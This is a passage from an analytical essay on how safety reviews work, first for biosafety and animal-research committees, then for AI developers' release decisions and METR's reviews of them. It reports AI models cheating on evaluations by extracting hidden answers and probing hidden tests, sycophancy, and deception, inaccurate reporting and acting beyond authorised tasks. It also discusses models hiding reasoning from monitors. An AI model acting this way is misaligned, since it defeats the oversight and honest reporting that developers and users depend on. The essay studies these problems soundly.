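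Planting errors takes up members' time, and some will resent it. Having outside experts reassess a sample of old approvals would burden members less. But the experts would be working from the same forms, so they would miss the same omissions unless they also visited the laboratory or talked to its staff.

### Committees that did not meet

Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that in 2004 an activist named Edward Hammond asked 390 IBCs for their minutes, which NIH requires them to provide to the public. Many universities declined, and some did not seem to have an active committee.

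Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave a congressional subcommittee a long list of committee failures. He ran the Sunshine Project, which monitored research on biological weapons, and he wanted fewer laboratories to do such research. He was looking for failures, so his examples can't show how common they were, but he often relied on what the institutions themselves had told him. At Utah State University, he wrote, the committee first met only after he had asked for its minutes. Its leaders then gave members a list of the projects that the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. A company called AlphaVax recorded that its committee "met and reviewed" an amendment in July 2006, although the company had conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003.

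If nobody read these protocols, the approvals were rubber stamps. But someone may still review protocols when a committee doesn't meet. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair told Hammond that he alone had reviewed and approved every protocol for the past year. This broke the rules, and he was a junior academic, but he may have read each one closely.

In 2006 Hammond asked every registered IBC for three years of minutes. From the replies he picked 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above, and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. He presented the results in tables prepared with Margaret Race of the SETI Institute.

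| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Review of every grant that appeared to need level 3 | 2 |
| Review of at least half of these grants, but not all | 11 |
| Review of some, but less than half | 28 |
| Review of none | 27 |
| No grant of this kind in the databases | 32 |

Hammond concluded that an outsider could verify full oversight at only 2% of the institutions. This slightly understates the rate, because 32 of them had no grants to match. Among the other 68, the figure is 3%, and 40% had minutes that showed no review of any relevant grant.

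Some of that 40% may have reviewed dangerous projects without leaving a record that Hammond could match to a grant. Only 27 of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, and only 12 routinely described the biological systems used to carry the engineered genes, though NIH had told them to do both. A third of the committees reviewed only work with engineered genetic material, although NIH preferred them to cover other biological hazards too, so a grant to study a natural pathogen might never have reached them.

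So Hammond's numbers are good evidence that outsiders could not check the committees, but weaker evidence that the committees were not checking the science. Institutions have been posting IBC minutes online since 2025, which should make his comparison much easier to repeat, though it will be of little use where the minutes leave out the organism.

Hammond also described a case where the committee did meet but, in his view, made the wrong decision. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison worked at level 3 with DNA copies of the entire Ebola virus genome. Hammond wrote that the NIH Guidelines called for level 4, because nobody had made the copies permanently unable to produce live virus. The committee had approved the work, and NIH had funded it without noticing the problem. If he was right, the committee could have caught the error by comparing the experiment with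 a public rule, which requires no hidden information and is the kind of checking a committee ought to do best.

NIH can accept an institution's word as readily as a committee accepts a PI's. After Hammond complained about the Venter Institute in 2004, NIH asked the institute whether its committee was overseeing research. The institute replied that nine projects had not been properly reviewed and that another 116 genetic engineering projects did not need review. Its committee then reviewed the nine, and NIH said it was satisfied. Hammond found nothing in the correspondence to suggest that NIH had checked the other 116, which the institute itself had judged exempt.

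### What the surveys measured, and what happened at Virginia Tech

A group of researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that responded failed to train their members, and many conducted expedited reviews without input from the full committee. Both practices violate NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal procedure for submitting relevant experiments to the committee for review.

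These answers are fairly credible because the institutions were admitting to their own failings. They may even understate the problem, since an institution that neglects its committee is less likely to fill in a survey about it. But the surveys asked about procedure, and a procedural violation can matter a great deal or hardly at all. An expedited review by one expert may be nearly as good as a full meeting at which everyone else defers to that expert. By contrast, if an institution has no way to make sure that experiments reach its committee, even a good committee can't detect flaws in the ones it never hears about.

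None of this shows how many hazards the committees missed. An institution could train every member, hold every meeting and still approve a dangerous protocol because the PI had described it wrongly, while one that broke several rules could miss nothing because its work was simple and its officer was good. To find out, somebody would have to compare the committees' decisions with a separate assessment of the same experiments. NIH's *IBC self-assessment* (2014) would not fill the gap, because it helps an institution judge whether it meets the NIH Guidelines, not whether it has missed hazards.

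Asking members for their own opinion is even less informative. Varga describes a survey of American animal committees in which 98% of respondents believed that their committee advanced animal welfare. They may be right, but members of a rubber-stamping committee could easily believe the same.

A case at Virginia Tech came closer to a proper test. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the university's IBC in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee was not functioning properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who later became chair, told Undark that researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt.

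Under Adelman, the committee assigned each protocol, typically 50 to 100 pages long, to members with relevant expertise. If nobody at the university knew the pathogen or the method, he sent the protocol to someone at another institution. The members also discussed whether the scientist had the experience, training and laboratory space to do the work safely. Each of these steps gave reviewers a chance to find a flaw, and by Adelman's account the earlier reviews had offered few such chances.

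The re-evaluation was also a natural experiment, because a Virginia Tech committee under pressure from NIH reviewed a set of old approvals again. If it had raised the containment level for a third of the projects, that would have been strong evidence that the earlier reviews had missed things. If it had changed almost nothing, the PIs had probably been describing and classifying their work well all along, and the old committee had been fortunate to have reliable applicants. Undark does not report how many approvals changed, so Adelman's description of rubber-stamping rests on his experience of how the reviews worked, not on a count of what they missed.

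Adelman was also seeking tenure at the time, which required the approval of more senior academics. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short, and some of these conversations became confrontational. A chair in that position might fully understand a protocol and still hesitate to object. The minutes would then look the same as if he had noticed nothing wrong.

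### Three meetings in New York

In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for their IBC minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months.

An Undark reporter who observed three meetings saw brisk discussion of a wide range of research. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which laboratories often use to deliver genes, belonged at level 1 or level 2. At NYU Langone, the committee considered whether a laboratory's precautions were enough for a strain of SARS-CoV-2 adapted to infect mice. At Columbia, a community member with experience of clinical research questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from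 mingling.

At least some members of these committees had clearly read the protocols before voting. The debate at New York Medical College was about containment, the judgement that NIH most wants a committee to make for itself. The question at Columbia shows how much a reviewer can do with the applicant's own facts. Anyone who read that the laboratory would hold both viruses could ask about mixing them, but a reviewer would have had no reason to ask if the PI had failed to mention one.

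The three meetings are a small, non-random sample. The institutions that let a reporter in were probably among the more confident of the eight, and the members knew they were being observed. At NYU Langone, communications and legal staff sat in with the reporter. Still, an informed argument about adeno-associated viruses would be hard to stage. The meetings show that some committees can review a protocol properly, but not how many do so without an observer present.

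They also suggest that committees can improve. According to Hammond, Rockefeller University's committee met only once in 2003, to review a single project, and had not met before that since 1998. Rockefeller was later among the four that sent Undark minutes and an invitation.

Defenders of the system argue that institutions have good reason to take biosafety seriously. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that institutions can't be complacent because a weak committee can lead to trouble in so many ways, and that in her experience weak programmes are rare. Jessica Tucker of NIH said that her staff could step in when they identified problems, as NIH did at Virginia Tech. Adelman came away convinced that a committee can be effective with a committed chair and strong university support. Even Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic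 of US biosafety policy, said that the Rutgers committee he had served on for 20 years worked well.

Johnson's view deserves some weight because she has seen many programmes from the inside. But an institution only has to fear trouble if somebody is likely to find out. Tucker acknowledged that NIH does not audit committees, and Hammond could not identify any case up to 2007 in which NIH had suspended an institution's funding over its IBC. When a committee misses a hazard, its institution will usually not learn of it, because most hazards do not lead to an accident.

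Many of the worst examples are about twenty years old, and practice may have changed since. But *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on national surveys, interviews and workshops, calls the practice of biosafety "fragmented, uneven" and highly dependent on each institution's resources and expertise. If that is right, Johnson and Hammond may both have accurately described the committees they knew, and an approval from an unfamiliar IBC is hard to interpret without knowing something about the committee.

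### When two committees read the same protocol

Researchers have run more controlled studies on the committees that review animal experiments. As with IBCs, scientists from the institution usually dominate these committees, and members rely on the applicant's written account. But these committees decide whether the research justifies the harm to the animals and how to reduce that harm, while an IBC decides how to contain a biological hazard. The results therefore apply only partly to IBCs.

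In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had 50 American committees review 150 protocols that other committees had already judged. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

This result is worse than it may sound. Suppose again that 20% of protocols are dangerous, and that each committee refuses 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Each committee then refuses 22% of all protocols. If they judge separately, one committee should refuse about 48% of the protocols the other refused, because refused protocols are much more likely to be dangerous. If it refuses only 22% of them, the same rate as for all protocols, at least one committee is not responding to anything the other can see.

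In a real study, chance could hide a weak relationship, especially if the original committees disapproved only a few protocols. Two committees could also read a protocol with equal care and still disagree, because they may have different reasons for refusing protocols. But to an outsider, approval by a committee like this is worth little more than approval by the committee in the table that refused at random, because another committee might well have decided the other way.

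The study's reviewers also judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. All of these protocols had already gone through review elsewhere. Perhaps the original committees were too lenient with their colleagues. Or they may have known things that were not on the form, such as how a particular laboratory usually works, and so had good reason to trust a badly written protocol. That trust would be justified, but there would be no record of the reasons for it that another reviewer could check.

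Varga reports that committee members differed significantly on every aspect they rated except the expected pain to the animals, for which they had detailed criteria. Dresser found a similar pattern in 1989, when she asked 32 American committees to review four invented protocols. According to Varga, the committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether using animals was justified.

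This is mildly encouraging for biosafety, because choosing a containment level is more like rating pain than like deciding whether an experiment is worth an animal's life, and IBCs have published risk groups and containment rules to work from. IBCs should agree most where the rules are most specific, as they are for the bird flu experiments discussed earlier, and less where NIH lists factors and leaves the members to weigh them. Agreement alone would not show that they were right, since two committees that approved everything would also agree perfectly.

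It is still uncertain how well biosafety reviewers agree in practice. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, note that there is little empirical research on how far reviewers agree about the risk of projects whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. For ordinary biosafety, institutions may already have some of the data, because several committees often review the same project. Caruso, Myatt and Bierer (2020) explain in *Innovation in biosafety oversight* that when several institutions work on one project with engineered genetic material, each site generally needs its own IBC review. They helped develop an agreement that lets one committee review a project for all the sites, partly because duplicate reviews cause delay "without evidence of increased safety".

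Duplicate reviews already provide a way to check committees against each other, even if they add nothing else. If five committees have read the same protocol and only one of them asked for more containment, either that committee was too cautious or the other four missed something. Comparing such decisions would be worthwhile before replacing five committees with one.

### Approving applications with missing answers

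The omissions that reviewers accept in applications can also show what they take on trust. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* (Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,277 applications for animal experiments that Swiss authorities approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Swiss law requires the authorities to weigh the harm to the animals against the knowledge to be gained. A badly designed experiment may produce no reliable knowledge, so design quality should matter to the decision.

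Vogt and colleagues looked for seven standard measures against bias, including assigning animals to groups at random and blinding, which means the person assessing the results does not know which animals got the treatment. They counted a measure if it appeared in even one experiment in an application. The most common measure, naming the main outcome in advance, appeared in only 18.5% of the applications, and a statistical analysis plan appeared in 2.4%. They found none of the seven measures in 56% of the applications.

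Applicants had no reason to mention some of the measures, because the form did not ask about them. But it did ask for the main outcome, a sample size calculation and a statistical analysis plan. If the authorities had insisted on answers to these three questions, every application would have contained at least three of the seven measures. Applicants were capable of filling in the form, since the typical application contained about 80% of the other required details that Vogt and colleagues checked, such as the number of animals and what would happen to them at the end. Varga describes a similar finding from Sweden, where committees in 2002 often approved work with genetically modified animals despite insufficient information on ethically relevant points.

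Vogt and colleagues sampled only approved applications, so they could not tell whether the authorities had refused others for poor design. The authorities could also argue that other scientists should judge the science. Vogt and colleagues reply that many applications, especially from companies, had never been through scientific peer review.

The authorities may have been right to trust the applicants. Vogt and colleagues also surveyed Swiss animal researchers and found that they probably used these measures more often than publications suggest, although there was considerable room for improvement. Many of the approved experiments may therefore have been better than their applications suggested. But an authority that read only the application could not tell whether a researcher who left the answer blank would use the measures.

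## How AI developers' own tests enter the decision to release a model

The Swiss authorities had little information except what applicants wrote. An AI developer's staff can test the model itself, but they sometimes rely on evidence that could not have revealed a problem. They also have to decide how to score each test and what to do when the evidence conflicts.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on whether its models could automate research and development (R&D). The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance a dangerous field, or AI itself, too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines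 the evidence for that conclusion.

Anthropic had tests of how well a model works on its own, but its models scored so highly on most of them that the tests could no longer show the limits of their abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

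An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have had to pick the same answer. If all 16 had put it at 40%, they could all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model likely to meet the threshold. But a 40% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold within three months is not a very low risk. The survey could have shown that employees thought the danger more likely than not, but it couldn't show whether they thought the risk was small or fairly large.

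Eleven employees chose the lowest answer at first, and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted the five by direct message. Anthropic said they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The risk report still stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

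Anthropic's explanation is plausible. People could easily misread a question about replacing a junior colleague within three months, given modest improvements to the software, and asking them what they meant is sensible. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It did worry that people might feel more pressure to answer reassuringly in a conversation than on a form.

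Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which can make the survey understate their concern even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose that 8 of 16 employees think a model is close to the threshold and 8 do not, and that 2 people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The errors cancel out, and the survey correctly shows 8 worried employees. If the company then contacts only the 8 who appear worried, the 2 who misread the question will correct themselves, and the count will fall to 6. The company doesn't contact the 2 worried employees who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so their errors remain. The final count is therefore less accurate than the original, even though each correction was right. Following up with all 16 employees, or with a random selection, would have avoided this bias.

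The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, one of the safety levels in Anthropic's policy, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision on whether the model had reached that level for AI research. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it acceptable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the framing made some people more likely to understate what the model could do.

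METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well, however Anthropic worded it. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey. It was especially sceptical that they could judge how much more a model could do with better tools when they had not used the model much.

### Sorting the flaws

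METR rated each issue it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, while a critical one would probably change it. METR rated none as critical. The table sorts the issues by the four things a reviewer may accept without checking: facts, test results, interpretation and classification.

| Flaw | What it affects | METR's rating |
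|---|---|---|
| The risk report left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements the survey asked about | Facts (what Anthropic asked) | Minor |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Results | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who gave more worrying answers | Results | Minor |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Results | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Results | Minor |
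| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Results, and their interpretation as a very low risk | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of what a model can do | Interpretation | Significant |
| Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for other dangerous fields without arguing for it | Interpretation | Significant |
| Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not fully automate research | Classification | Significant |

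METR expected Anthropic to correct two of these flaws, the missing answer and the missing word, and published a second version of its review that assumed those corrections. Anthropic could fix only these two by editing a sentence, and most of the others require new evidence. METR recommended a larger, neutrally worded survey that would also record how long each person had used the model. It suggested letting employees answer "<1%" or give any percentage they liked. It also proposed measures that do not depend on opinion, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are becoming and how much it spends on research inputs.

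The flaw in classification could matter most in the long run. Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that a model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only set the direction. Such a model would not fully automate research, but it could speed up AI progress enormously and so create much the same danger. A perfect survey of employees would not have fixed this flaw, because the question itself used the wrong threshold.

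Readers of the risk report could have spotted some of the survey's problems, such as the small sample. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR, but not in the report, that one employee had never answered. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and the details that made the criticism possible.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone. Anthropic's private material helped, including examples of the model's mistakes and results from monitoring how fast its models were improving, but METR still didn't think it was enough. METR was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research.

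These are good reasons for a reviewer in May, but they are of limited use to one deciding in February whether to release the model. An outside organisation can run its tests before a release, but evidence from months of public use is available only afterwards. If the evidence available beforehand is inadequate, a company that goes ahead is partly using the release to find out whether the model is safe to release. This may cause no harm when the true risk is low, as METR thinks it was here. With a more dangerous model, the company could discover the danger through an accident.

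Public use of AI models also reveals some dangers more readily than others. If a model could do a chemist's whole job, some of its many users would probably notice. But if AI models start to speed up AI research, the effect will show up first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders see little.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached a new threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data for its next review of the subject, published on November 5, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic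 using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control of the process. METR had raised the possibility of a large acceleration without full automation in May, and it no longer looked hypothetical.

METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic's August claim was false. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation gives an AI speed-up of 1.8 times, just under Anthropic's threshold. At the top of METR's range, the speed-up would be 2.6 times, well over the threshold. METR's figure also describes October, by which time Anthropic had trained newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic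 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

The November findings also give some support to METR's doubts about surveys. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the company's pace of progress, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But a reviewer who had only the staff's estimates could easily have overestimated the acceleration. In February, the concern was the opposite, that staff would underestimate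 what a model could do. Employees' opinions can mislead in either direction, so a reviewer can't simply correct for a bias in the company's favour.

### Two reviews that accepted Anthropic's case

METR has been more satisfied with Anthropic's evidence on sabotage. The worry is that a model might act on its own aims and help cause a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 was very low, though not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

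Anthropic's argument rested on several claims. It described nine routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and gave reasons for thinking each unlikely. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. The first claim supports the argument even if the evidence about the model's goals is imperfect, because a model that often makes mistakes in tasks that take more than tens of minutes will struggle to carry out an elaborate plot.

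METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much could be learned from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic assumed that a model with deceptive motives would show some sign of them. METR replied that the model might have learned not to write deceptive reasoning down, especially if training had penalised it for doing so. In that case, the absence of suspicious reasoning would be weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

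METR needed to know how much pressure the training had put on the model's chain of thought. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic initially indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication within Anthropic. An applicant can therefore get a basic fact about its own model wrong without meaning to mislead, and a reviewer can sometimes uncover the error just by asking a follow-up question.

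The review also improved the report in other ways. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of which were new. But METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into each model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to find out whether they would give the same ones, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

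METR checked whether the conclusion followed from the evidence and whether the evidence was reasonably complete, but it relied on Anthropic for many of the facts. It acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. This limits how much its agreement supports the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, the model later at issue in the survey. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. One concern was that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in real use. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which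 suggested there might be more. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Even in this case, where METR accepted the developer's conclusion, some of its confidence came from events after the release. Compared with the survey case, more of the support for the conclusion came from Anthropic's own evidence on sabotage.

### What OpenAI did with 17 recommendations

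OpenAI tried another kind of outside review before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further, in August 2025. OpenAI can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. It therefore wanted to know what would happen if somebody deliberately retrained gpt-oss to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, so it did the retraining itself and tested the result.

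OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods but not to repeat its experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments. This is a reasonable argument for a methods review, since an outsider's weak attempt to retrain the model would have revealed little about the worst case. But OpenAI still chose the experiments and produced all the results.

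METR (2025), one of the reviewers, did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's guidelines limited recommendations to those the company could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, while METR's own table lists 8 as implemented. The discrepancy may come from a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

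| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

Several changes improved the evidence. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find and fix errors in biology procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert score on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a small change on this test could affect whether OpenAI judged a model to have "High" capability, the level that concerned the reviewers. METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran it on all the models. It also added training material that resembled the test more closely, so that a poor score would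 be less likely to reflect poor preparation.

OpenAI did not fully act on METR's urgent recommendation that it provide and justify clear criteria for deciding that a model has High capability. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other considerations. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. It also asked METR to remove a passage about how the published paper differed from an earlier draft on this point, saying that drafts are confidential, and METR removed it.

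If OpenAI fixed its thresholds in advance, that could stop staff from changing them after seeing a score. But outsiders cannot confirm that it did so, or that the thresholds were sensible. METR could help OpenAI measure the model's abilities better, but it could not tell what score would have stopped the release. METR suggested a workable compromise: developers would share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests, and update them from time to time.

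### One set of test runs, three results

A developer can publish its thresholds and still have a lot of discretion over the score, as METR found when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half of the time. METR measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to score its work.

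METR's standard method marks attempts that involve cheating as failures. METR also calculated the horizon in two other ways, once counting these attempts as successes and once excluding them.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

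The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule, but shorter than it under the other two.

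None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so the strict rule can understate its ability. Under the lenient rule, the model gets credit for work it did not do, though breaking into a test environment is a skill that a safety reviewer should care about. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

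METR published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that wanted to release a model could have reported only the lowest, 11.3 hours, and still described its method accurately. It could have chosen the rule before seeing the results, because METR's standard rule produces that figure. Readers also need to know how often the model cheated and how much the figure depends on the rule.

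After the independent measurement failed, METR, the outside evaluator, still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the applicant, had supplied.

METR found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed undesirable behaviour and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR did not think that ordinary testing before release could distinguish a safer model from one that was better at hiding misbehaviour. To tell them apart, METR would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

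### Good scores and a feeling that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, when its quantitative test results conflicted with its testers' judgments. The update turned out to make the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

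To review the update, OpenAI staff ran standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests focused mostly on what a malicious user could do with it. Experienced employees also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

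The update generally did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

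The decision is easier to understand than it may look in hindsight, because the testers had a vague impression, while the numbers came from structured tests and real users. A company would release very little if it held back every update somebody disliked.

But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the problem that mattered, although its researchers were already working on related issues. The update's training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably pushed the model towards agreeableness. The user trial then used the same kind of ratings, among other measures, to judge whether the update was an improvement. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial could favour a sycophantic model. Its good result was therefore hardly independent confirmation that the update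 was better.

The testers' unease was therefore weak evidence, but it was almost the only evidence OpenAI had that could have revealed the fault. A reviewer who adds up the favourable and unfavourable signals will get such a case wrong. The reviewer would do better to ask whether each favourable result would have been different if the suspected problem were real.

This account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to include. It is still fairly credible, because OpenAI admitted that it had overlooked a warning and lacked a relevant test. The company promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure the problem perfectly and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI could reverse the error by withdrawing the model, which took only about 24 hours, but it could not have done so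 with an open-weight model.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company announced that the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without asking for instructions.

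The test results were mixed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would continue when it should stop. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

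OpenAI gave up a planned release because its own tests detected a problem, which shows that a developer will not always find a way to approve its own model. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, since the company blocked the model over its behaviour even though the model had improved in other ways.

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its process can catch faults of this kind, but not how often it does. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many serious faults the same tests missed in models that OpenAI did release. One well-founded refusal does not show that a test is strict, because even the test described earlier, which an applicant designed to win approval, correctly rejects most unsafe proposals. OpenAI's testers were also able to find the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision is no evidence about faults that a model conceals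 better.

The circumstances make it harder to say what OpenAI would do at another time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, and that training of its most advanced models was on hold after another incident. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been unusually risky for the business that week. OpenAI may well have refused for safety reasons alone, but the public evidence can't show whether the business risk also influenced the decision.

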